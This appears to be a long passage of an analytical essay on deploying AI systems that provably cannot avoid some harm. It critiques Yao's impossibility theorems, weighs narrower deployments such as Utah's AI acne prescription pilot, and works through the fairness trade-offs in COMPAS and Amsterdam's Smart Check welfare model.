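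Other limits protect rights. In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguishes the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question, but Nussbaum argues that it can't answer the tragic one and often obscures it. A ranking always has a top option, even if every option involves serious wrongdoing.

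Suppose each wrongful decision in the office example takes away a home that somebody has a basic right to. The new system would do this to fewer people than the present process, but it would still seriously wrong 200 people a year. Whether this is a reason not to deploy depends on the third option, dropping the task. If the office can do that without seriously wronging anyone, it has an acceptable option, and people who put rights before benefits should choose it. If dropping the task would leave other people homeless, every option involves a serious wrong, and the office can't use the tragic question to choose among them.

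Nussbaum thinks the question is worth asking even then, because it helps people design a society where such choices come up less often. The office might deploy the better system for now while pressing for more housing.

### Does it follow that AI can't be safety-critical?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes a much more general argument from fixed limits on risk. Safety engineers often use an F–N curve, which caps the frequency F of accidents that kill N people. The usual form is F × N^α ≤ k, where k is a constant and α is at least 1. If α is 2, the cap for accidents that kill 100 people is one ten-thousandth of the cap for accidents that kill one. Yao reasons that more capable AI systems could cause larger disasters, so the error rate society tolerates must fall towards zero. Yao presents theorems intended to show that nobody can find, verify or train a system that safe, and concludes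 that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical" in the engineering sense.

That conclusion comes from two definitions and doesn't need the theorems. Yao holds that safety-critical engineering depends on listing every way a system can fail, and that AI is by definition for problems where nobody can make such a list. But when Yao describes normal engineering practice, the list only has to cover "credible" failures. Yao also considers commercial aviation the best safety-critical system people have built, while noting that it spent a century learning from fatal crashes, so its engineers evidently hadn't listed every failure in advance. The second definition is too broad, since people also use machine learning for narrow tasks, and Yao cites a method that has verified properties of neural networks on bounded problems.

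The theorems also have difficulties. To show how hard it can be to check a system, Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system with 2^m possible inputs, which is safe on all of them only if the formula is always true. Nobody knows a fast way to check this for every formula, so nobody has a fast way to verify every system. (The problem is coNP-complete.) But this doesn't mean that every individual system is hard to verify, and engineers can choose designs that are easier to check.

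The proof also applies only when the tolerated error rate is below 2^−m, which is one bad input among all 2^m possible inputs. A tolerance of one in a billion is below 2^−m only when m is 29 or less, and a computer could then try every input, since there are at most about 537 million. For larger m, the proof doesn't cover that tolerance, so Yao is wrong to say that it does for any sufficiently complex system. About three billion random tests without a failure would then give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. Running that many tests might be impractical, and they would have to resemble the cases that the system meets in use, but the theorem doesn't address either problem.

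According to another theorem, the safe settings of a neural network's parameters take up zero volume among all possible settings, so training would almost never reach one. The proof relies on the fact that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters, and on the claim that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network below the required margin. But continuity implies that a network with margin to spare stays safe under every sufficiently small change, so the safe settings around it have positive volume. In support of the theorem, Yao randomly sampled 50,000 simple systems and found that 186 (0.372%) met a 1% hazard threshold. Safe systems were rare in this sample, but a set with zero volume should have produced none, and developers don't choose parameters at random.

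Yao makes safe systems look rarer still by assuming that only one pattern of behaviour is safe. A system that answers yes or no to each of 16 inputs has 65,536 possible patterns, so on this assumption 1 in 65,536 is safe. But if a wrong answer is dangerous for only three of the inputs, 1 in 8 is safe.

Yao makes a stronger argument that no finite set of tests can rule out a failure on an untested input. This is also true of ordinary complex software, and it is a good reason to distrust a supplier who promises perfect safety. But even if all the theorems held, the responses Yao lists are to limit what AI systems can do, accept a risk that nobody can fully verify, or invent new safety methods, none of which is a general refusal to deploy.

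People can also have good reasons to use a system they can't fully verify. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that users with sound judgement and enough knowledge of how a system functions can use it responsibly without understanding its inner workings. In one of the paper's examples, a security system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human operator checks the video and prevents any harm. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon that is out of contact with its operator, nobody may be able to stop it after it picks the wrong target. The case against deploying the weapon is much stronger than against the security system, although both could make the same mistake.

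## The case for deploying on a narrower task

An organisation that provably cannot remove some harm from its AI system can also deploy it on a narrower task, which is one of van Lier and colleagues' alternatives to non-deployment. The impossibility theorems can help it decide where to set the task's limits.

A theorem holds only under its assumptions. An organisation has to accept the assumptions that describe the world, such as how often people in each group reoffend, but it can change those that describe the job. For example, Pérez-Acle's proof about rulebooks no longer applies if a company stops every program after ten minutes. Each assumption that an organisation can drop allows a narrower deployment to which the theorem doesn't apply.

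On the narrower task, the proof that some requirement must fail no longer applies, but the system could still be unsafe, so the organisation has to test how much harm it does. The narrower task also excludes some useful work, since a ten-minute limit stops useful programs that need an hour.

### Fewer people or inputs

The fairness theorem doesn't apply when the outcome is equally common in both groups. Raghavan points out that a system could therefore meet all the conflicting criteria on a subset of cases, if it can find a subset where the base rates match. Suppose a court sees 1,000 defendants from each of two groups:

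| Defendants | Group A | Reoffend | Group B | Reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrest | 500 | 50 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Earlier arrests | 500 | 350 (70%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

If the court uses a risk score only for first arrests, the base rate is 10% in both groups, so a score can be calibrated and also have balanced errors. Equal base rates don't guarantee both properties, and the court would still have to check for them.

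The other 700 defendants still need a decision. Base rates differ between the two groups among these defendants, so anyone who predicts their risk faces the original conflict, and so does the court's process as a whole. The restriction also leaves out half of group A but only a fifth of group B.

### Fewer permitted actions

An organisation can also remove a system's ability to do certain things. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study AI agents, which take actions such as sending payments. They compare three types of control: review, which catches harmful actions; reversal, which undoes them; and prevention, which makes them impossible. They prove that no amount of review or reversal can replace prevention if the harm is irreversible.

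The proof uses expected shortfall, which here means the average loss in the worst 1% of an agent's sessions. If an irreversible disaster costs at least θ and happens in a share p of sessions, with p below 1%, the expected shortfall is at least θ × p / 0.01. In the paper's illustrative figures, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%, so this minimum is nearly $30,000. The organisation in the example accepts at most $2,500. Better review and reversal can nearly eliminate its other losses, but they cannot lower this minimum. The cheapest acceptable design removes about 99% of the agent's capacity for disaster.

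The conclusion follows almost directly from the proof's assumption that review can't stop the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this assumption has to be defended for each system and is "not a universal law". If reviewers block a share q of the disasters, the minimum loss falls to (1 − q) times its original value. To reduce it from $30,000 to $2,500, they would have to block about 92%. Disasters in the paper's simulation usually cost more than $50,000, which raises the average to about $148,000 and the required share to more than 98%. Reviewers might achieve that if every payment waits for a clerk, but they can't if payments leave immediately.

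A company could let an agent read customers' accounts and draft refunds without giving it any means of sending money. Giving the agent permission to send money but telling it not to is a weaker restriction, because an attacker may find a way to use that permission. The same reasoning is behind limits on what agents may do after reading untrusted text.

### Less authority

A system with less authority can still propose an action, but a person decides whether it happens. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software around a language model can include approval checkpoints, which limit how far an agent acts independently. A checkpoint before an irreversible payment lets a reviewer stop the payment, so Nagaraj and Lee's assumption no longer holds.

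Dividing authority can also ease the conflict between fairness criteria. Raghavan describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar in which an algorithm produces risk scores and a person turns them into yes-or-no decisions using a fixed cut-off. They show that the scores can be calibrated while the decisions have equal error rates, because the two requirements apply to different stages. But the person must follow the cut-off mechanically, and a judge may not be allowed to do that.

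A person who approves everything adds no protection, and one who uses the advice selectively may introduce new disparities, as judges did in the experiment with invented court cases. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents can act too fast for people to intervene. They add that an organisation loses control as its agents start dealing with other organisations' agents. An insurer can put a checkpoint in its own claims system, but not in a garage's agent that acts on the insurer's messages.

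### A changed purpose

An organisation can keep a prediction but change how it uses the result. Raghavan discusses two such proposals for criminal justice. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), warns against treating risk as blame and wants courts to read a high score as a sign that someone needs support. *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), by Chelsea Barabas and colleagues, proposes using causal methods to find out why people appear high-risk and what might reduce the risk without punishing them.

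The disparities remain when a tool is used only to offer support, because the same theorem applies to predictions of who needs it. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 200 people in one group and 100 in another, equally large group as likely to miss a court date. If the court jails everyone flagged, 100 more people in the first group than in the second lose their freedom unnecessarily. If it instead offers everyone flagged a text reminder and a lift, the difference is 100 unneeded offers. Each error does far less harm when the court offers help, even though the error rates are the same.

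The change can also reverse which group is worse off. Among defendants who were later rearrested, COMPAS gave white defendants lower scores than Black defendants. A low score is an advantage when courts use it to decide whom to jail. If they used it to decide whom to help, white defendants who needed help would be more likely than Black defendants to miss out.

Barabas and colleagues' proposal requires a different prediction as well as a different response. One defendant might have a 70% chance of missing court with or without a lift, while another has a 60% chance that a lift would cut to 20%. A risk score ranks the first defendant higher, but a lift would help the second more.

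This argument works only if the support stays voluntary. If a court orders flagged defendants to attend weekly appointments and jails those who miss them, wrong predictions can again put people in jail. The court also still has to decide whom to release before trial, since a tool for arranging lifts doesn't make that decision.

### Utah's acne pilot

Regulators can combine several restrictions and then loosen them in stages. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The pilot shows what a restricted deployment can look like, although no theorem proves that some bad acne prescriptions are unavoidable.

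The app scores the severity of a patient's acne from photographs of their face and their medical history. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that only adults can use the app and that it refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. The app can only choose from a list of preapproved topical treatments, so it can't prescribe pills or devise its own treatment.

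*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages in which the AI system gains authority. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, so they might disagree with up to 20 of 500, probably over fairly minor matters. Rare harms are much harder to detect. If a serious reaction affects one patient in 1,000, there is about a 60% chance that none of 500 patients will have it. Restricting the system to treatments with known and mostly mild side effects therefore does more to limit rare harms than the review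 stages do.

The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from using its exemption to offer anything outside its written proposal. Nolla's terms of service can't exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs. But the agreement covers only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration.

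### Deployment as a social experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel gives a more general argument for starting small. Some effects of a new technology appear only when people use it in ordinary life, so introducing it is a kind of experiment on society, even if nobody planned one. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he proposes conditions for doing this responsibly, based on principles from medical ethics. Among other things, the people in charge should run such an experiment only if they have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. They should contain those risks, monitor the results, expand gradually, and be able and willing to stop. The people exposed should know about the experiment and be able to withdraw.

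Utah's pilot fits much of this description, since it expands gradually and patients choose to sign up. A court's risk tool fits less well, because a defendant usually can't withdraw from the procedure.

If an office dismisses the staff who used to handle its cases, it may have to keep using a bad system because nobody else can do the work. To be able to stop using the system, an office would need to keep some of those staff, or have a quick way of replacing them, until it has enough evidence to rely on the system.

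Experiments are also a poor way to learn about catastrophic harms, because the first clear result may be a catastrophe. Staged deployment is most useful when early failures are small, visible and repairable. If an action is irreversible, an organisation would do better to remove the system's ability to take it first, and restore that ability only if other evidence, such as tests in a simulated environment, shows that the risk is acceptable.

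### How restrictions fail

A restriction can remove much of the benefit that justified the system. If the office in the earlier example uses its system for only 2,500 cases to stay within its limit, it spares 25 people a year from harm instead of 100, and the present process still harms 225 people in the other 7,500 cases. The benefit may be even smaller if the office chooses easy cases, which people already handle well.

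Nolla hopes its app will help people who would otherwise go without care and leave dermatologists more time for complex cases. Both benefits are plausible, but the state would have to measure them. In a Utah pilot that began earlier, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state and the company agreed to collect core safety data first and leave economic and public health outcomes until later. That order makes sense, but safety data alone can't show whether the pilot is worthwhile.

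Limits also tend to loosen after launch. When the Doctronic pilot began in December 2025, it covered only renewals of about 190 common drugs, and a human doctor had to issue the first prescription, as Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) explains. Ten months later, Utah was allowing Nolla's AI to issue first prescriptions. By then it had also authorised two other companies' AIs, one for renewals and one for planning pelvic floor therapy, although neither pilot had started.

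This doesn't show that Utah was careless. Nolla's list of treatments is much shorter than Doctronic's, and the state says nobody has reported a serious safety incident in the renewal pilot. But a good record on renewals is weak evidence about first prescriptions, because a doctor has already decided that a renewed drug suits the patient. An outside team that attacked the renewal system also found possible vulnerabilities, which ordinary use might not reveal.

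The hardest objection to answer is that a restriction may just shift the harm to someone else. Nolla's system refers people with severe acne to a doctor, but those who live far from one may get no treatment. The company's figures would look good whether or not these patients were treated, because the figures don't include them. Sending cases to people reduces total harm only if those people handle them better than the system would.

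### What a restriction should include

To answer these objections, an organisation needs a boundary it can measure. It could limit the system to "adults whose severity score is below a stated value", which an auditor can check, rather than "simple cases", which is vague enough for staff to stretch gradually. The organisation should also count how many cases cross the boundary by mistake and follow what happens to the people outside it, so that it can tell whether the restriction prevented harm or moved it elsewhere.

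The deployment also needs a trigger for stopping, set before launch. The trigger should depend on the number of cases as well as the error rate. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, a limit of one irreversible disaster per 1,000 sessions would allow 1,000 disasters a year in a system that runs a million sessions a year.

A lower stopping number means faster reactions but more false alarms. Suppose the office uses its system for 2,500 cases and, leaving aside the legal limit of 50, wants to stop if the product turns out to be worse than expected. A good product would harm about 50 people. If the office stops at 51, it would stop a good product nearly half the time by chance. If it stops at 65, it would stop a good product only about 2% of the time. If a poor product harms 3.2% of people, the office would still stop it about 96% of the time, assuming the office notices every harm and cases are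 independent. For irreversible harms, the office might have to stop after a single event or a near miss.

Finally, the organisation should name the person who may widen the boundary and say what evidence that person needs. Their pay shouldn't depend on the number of users. In Utah, the company and the state's AI office and licensing division must all sign any change to Nolla's proposal. The evidence should come from the wider task, so a good record with acne creams wouldn't be enough to justify adding pills. Nagaraj and Lee would also require a new review whenever a supplier updates the underlying model, since an update can change how a system behaves even if its permissions stay the same.

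## Would the harm remain without the machine? Fairness in risk prediction

An organisation that rejects a risk tool usually still has to decide whom to detain, hire or investigate, so people make the predictions instead. The fairness theorem applies to their predictions too, so returning to human judgment doesn't remove the conflict between the fairness requirements. It might make the conflict larger or smaller, but the theorem alone can't show which.

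### Three requirements that can't all hold

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan set three requirements for a method that gives risk scores to people in two groups. The scores must be calibrated within each group. The average score of people who turn out to have the predicted outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who turn out not to have it. They proved that a method can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

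Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 reoffend in group A and 300 in group B. Calibrated scores add up to the number of people who reoffend, so they total 500 in group A and 300 in group B. Suppose also that reoffenders average 0.6 in both groups. In group A, their scores total 300, leaving 200 points for the other 500 people, an average of 0.4. In group B, their scores total 180, leaving 120 points for the other 700 people, an average of about 0.17. People who don't reoffend therefore get much higher scores on average in group A. Reoffenders and non-reoffenders can each have the same average score in both groups only if every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which requires perfect prediction.

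Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a version for tools that either flag people as high-risk or don't. This version replaces calibration with equal precision, where precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and replaces the average scores with two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders the tool flags, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it misses.

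Her proof rests on an identity that anyone can derive by counting. The tool correctly flags a number of people equal to the reoffenders × (1 − false negative rate). For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − precision)/precision people wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged people by the number of non-reoffenders gives:

false positive rate = base rate/(1 − base rate) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

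If precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, only the first term can differ, and it must differ when the base rates do. (A tool that never flags anyone wrongly escapes, since its false positive rate is zero everywhere, but few real tools come close.)

The table applies the identity to the same two groups. In the first two columns of figures, both groups have a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%. The last column shows group B's figures if the tool's designers require equal error rates instead.

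| | Group A | Group B, equal precision | Group B, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 | 700 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 | 280 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% | 40% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 39% |

To equalise the error rates in this way, the tool has to flag 160 more people in group B, none of whom would reoffend. A high-risk label is then right 60% of the time in group A but 39% of the time in group B.

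The designers could instead keep precision at 60% and lower the false positive rate in group A to 17%. The tool would then catch only about 129 of the 500 reoffenders in group A and miss the other 74%.

### COMPAS

Both proofs came out of an argument over COMPAS. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

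Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from Broward County supports both claims. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and its precision was about equal for Black and white defendants at any cut-off of 4 or more on its ten-point scale. Its error rates differed between the two groups across the range of cut-offs, including 7, which some of ProPublica's critics preferred. In these records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a tool with equal precision could not also have had equal error rates.

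The identity can be used to estimate roughly how much of the disparity was unavoidable. The first term, base rate/(1 − base rate), is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were the same for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which raised the ratio towards 2. Unequal base rates explain most of the disparity.

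Chouldechova also shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence. In the worked example with equal precision, people who would never have reoffended serve an average of 4.8 extra months in group A and 2.1 in group B. Whether that difference is unfair depends on moral arguments outside the identity.

### People who predict face the same conflict

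The identity involves only counts of people, so it holds for any yes-or-no decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. A judge who has never seen a risk score still detains some defendants who would not have reoffended and releases others who do. If base rates differ between groups, that judge's decisions can't have both equal precision and equal error rates across the groups either. This supports Raghavan's point, in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, that the difficulty comes from predicting risk at all, and it is a good reply to anyone who cites the theorem as a reason to go back to human judgement.

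People and software may still do different amounts of harm, because the conflict can be much smaller for a more accurate predictor. With the same base rates of 50% and 30%, a predictor with 90% precision that misses 10% of reoffenders has false positive rates of 10% and about 4%. The gap between the groups is 6 percentage points, compared with 23 in the original example. The theorem doesn't establish whether the judge or the software is more accurate. The New York bail study suggests that it may be the software, but other courts would have to check.

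A court could avoid the conflict by giving up prediction. If it chose half the defendants in each group by lottery, both error rates would be 50% in both groups, and precision would be 50% in group A and 30% in group B, so the identity would still hold. But nobody would be claiming that the chosen defendants were dangerous, so the court would have no reason to require equal precision. Courts could also follow Harcourt and punish people only for what they have done. Both options have drawbacks. If the court in the example released everyone, it would wrongly detain nobody but would release 800 people who go on to reoffend.

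### What deferral can change

Another possible solution is for the tool to pass some cases to a person. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) showed that a tool can have equal precision and equal error rates across groups on the cases it decides, as long as it defers the right ones. The method defers people until those who remain have the same spread of scores, and therefore the same base rate, in both groups.

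For example, suppose a calibrated tool gives everyone a score of either 60% or 10%, and flags those who score 60%:

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 60%, flagged | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Score of 10%, cleared | 200 | 600 | 100 |
| Deferred | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Base rate among decided cases | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Wrongly flagged | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| False positive rate among decided cases | 64% | 23% | 64% |

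After deferral, all the measures match, but the tool still flags the same 400 people in group B. The false positive rate there rises to 64% only because 450 people who won't reoffend are no longer counted. If a judge then clears all 500 deferred people, everyone ends up with the decision they would have had without deferral, and the overall false positive rate in group B is 23% again.

Canetti and colleagues warn that the theorem still applies to the whole process, including the deferred cases. They suggest the process might still count as fair if the second decision-maker never made mistakes, but note that a judge deciding on bail is prone to many.

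In a test on 5,278 COMPAS records, the method also deferred about 25% of all cases if it deferred only white defendants or an equal share of each group, and about 36% if it deferred only Black defendants. Most of the deferred defendants had scores near the top or bottom of the scale, where the tool was most confident. Organisations normally defer uncertain cases instead. Under this method, a defendant who is very probably safe to release could go back to jail to wait for another hearing.

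A simpler method defers only cases with scores in the middle. It deferred fewer than 20% of cases and made both flags and clearances about equally reliable for the two groups, but it was much stricter with Black defendants.

Deferral can still reduce mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained models to account for the weaknesses of the decision-maker they defer to as well as their own. In one test on COMPAS data, they simulated a decision-maker who was unreliable about younger defendants. The model learned to defer fewer of those cases, and the combination was more accurate than either the decision-maker or an ordinary model alone. A model that deferred based only on its own uncertainty did worse.

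A court should expect smaller gains. The simulated decision-makers were also software, and the researchers had given them data on whether each defendant went on to reoffend violently, which no judge can know in advance.

### How small the conflict can be

Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of precision and error rates, on a grid of possible values, that keep two groups within a chosen margin of each other. For base rates of 30% and 50%, as in the worked example, there are none with a margin of zero, 12 with a margin of 2 percentage points, 257 with 5 points and 2,269 with 10 points. The counts depend on how fine the grid is, but they rise quickly as the margin widens.

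Near-equality is harder to achieve when the outcome is rare. With a 5-point margin, base rates of 40% and 50% allow 1,116 combinations, while base rates of 10% and 20% allow 250, even though the groups differ by 10 points in both cases.

Bell and colleagues tested 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, using real data. In 29 of them, they could select some number of people while keeping all three measures nearly equal and losing no precision. One of the failures involved results from a German exam in Ukraine, where the outcome was about three times as common among rural students as among urban ones.

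These results are encouraging, but they have two weaknesses. The researchers already knew the true outcomes when they searched for suitable selections, so they proved that a fair selection existed but did not show how to find a model that would make it in advance.

An organisation can also easily meet a margin in percentage points by flagging very few people. If the tool in the worked example keeps its precision of 60% but misses 90% of reoffenders in both groups, its false positive rates fall to 6.7% and 2.9%, which are within 5 points of each other. But a non-reoffender in group A is still 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. An organisation should therefore limit the ratio as well as the difference, particularly when it selects only a small share of people for something harmful.

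### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to choose between fairness measures when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm in the national childcare benefits system had helped officials wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

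The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that investigators can demand welfare applicants' bank records, summon them to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to use Smart Check to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

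The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which lets people see how it calculates a score. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

There were problems with the training data, which came from 3,400 earlier investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, staff had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, while the existing process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled one group more often than another, the model could learn to do the same.

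The city chose to equalise the "false positive share", which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in their group. Its reasoning was that groups should share the burden of needless investigations equally. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
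| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, since flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

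Unusually, the city ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers. They were biased in the opposite direction, being more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, but they were less biased overall than the first model.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating, and more weight to those whose cases had not been. It did the reverse for Western applicants. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating.

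As a side effect, the correction substantially widened both the gap in the share of wrong flags and a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't looked at. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall wouldn't guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women.

### What happened in the pilot

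In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than the existing process, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The reports differ on whether the pilot included a direct comparison with caseworkers. The joint investigation states that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports' analysis states that a direct comparison was impossible because the model fully replaced the old process. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, may explain the difference. Staff checked applications after the model had labelled them, but no caseworker screened the same applications independently.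 If so, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers rests on a comparison with their earlier record.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm. Political pressure had been growing, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Caseworkers went back to screening applications, although the city's test had found them biased.

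### Did the theorem cause the failure?

The theorem helps explain the first model's results. Lighthouse Reports' figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data, and 47% of the Dutch ones, were worth investigating. With those base rates, any model with equal precision and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, which matches the first model's ratio. But these base rates can hardly describe all applicants, since caseworkers normally flagged so few people. The rates also depend on staff judgements that may have been biased.

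The theorem didn't prevent the city from reaching its own target, because an equal false positive share is not one of the theorem's requirements. In the worked example, a tool could flag 300 people in each group, 180 correctly and 120 wrongly, giving equal false positive shares and equal precision. Error rates would still differ, with the tool missing 64% of reoffenders in group A and 40% in group B, but the city hadn't set out to equalise them.

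The theorem only rules out closing all the gaps together. A more accurate model can still narrow several of them at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorem when it argues that reducing one kind of bias will "invariably" increase another if the true rates differ between groups.

The theorem also doesn't explain why Smart Check flagged too many people or why its bias changed direction. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the first problem came from a cut-off set too low, because the share of people worth investigating was far higher in the training data than in real life. A higher cut-off could have fixed that. The bias may have reversed because the correction suited the older applications but overshot on the new ones, though nobody has established this.

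Some of the reversal could also have been chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of them. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six.

### Three readings of the same case

People who favour deploying the best available system can object that the city held Smart Check to a standard its caseworkers also failed. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that stopping was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which has its own biases. This is a fair criticism of the city's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong. In the pilot, Smart Check led to more investigations without being clearly better at finding problems, so on that evidence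 it was no improvement on the caseworkers. The criticism is a better argument for further testing, or for an equally serious effort to correct the caseworkers' bias, than for deployment.

For opponents of deployment, the choice of fairness measure was always secondary. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to drop the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agrees that the existing process discriminates too, and says the council had always said so. De Zwart questions whether a city may judge people by such predictions at all. *Automating Suspicion* (2026), a report on risk profiling in areas such as crime and social security, calls the practice inherently discriminatory. Their objections, like Harcourt's objection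 to prediction, would still apply if the pilot's results had been perfectly equal, or if caseworkers picked out the suspicious applicants instead of the model.

Others would accept a narrower use. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews public algorithms, supports profiling welfare recipients only under strict conditions, one of which is that systems don't use protected characteristics such as gender. Smart Check met that condition and was still biased, so the condition alone doesn't prevent bias.

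De Zwart suggests changing the purpose by building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. A wrong flag might then mean an unnecessary letter instead of an unnecessary home visit.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who advised the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on fairness measures, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it should be possible to use such algorithms properly in some cases. But she doubts that this is efficient once a city has paid for all the necessary experts, and suggests that preventing fraud in the first place might work better.

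### What data would settle it

The dispute between people who want the best system and those who want a narrower one is partly about facts, and the pilot didn't collect the data needed to settle them. To get that data, the city would need to have caseworkers and the model independently screen the same random sample of applications. Investigators would then examine every application in the sample, flagged or not, without knowing who had flagged what. This would show the true base rates and how many cases the model and the caseworkers each miss. The pilot couldn't show these reliably because staff investigated only some of the unflagged applications, if any.

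The sample would also have to be large. If the model wrongly flags about 10% of men, the city would need roughly 3,200 men and 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 22% higher for women. That is four times as many applications as in the pilot. Comparing smaller groups, such as migrant women with children, would take many more.

Such a study would itself subject thousands of people to checks only because they were picked at random. The city could limit the harm by checking documents without visiting homes, though it might then miss some problems. *Automating Suspicion* also disputes the use of random samples as a source of truth for risk profiles, and investigators' subjective judgements would be a weakness of this study too. An easier first step would be to publish what the city already knows about its caseworkers. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare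 process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

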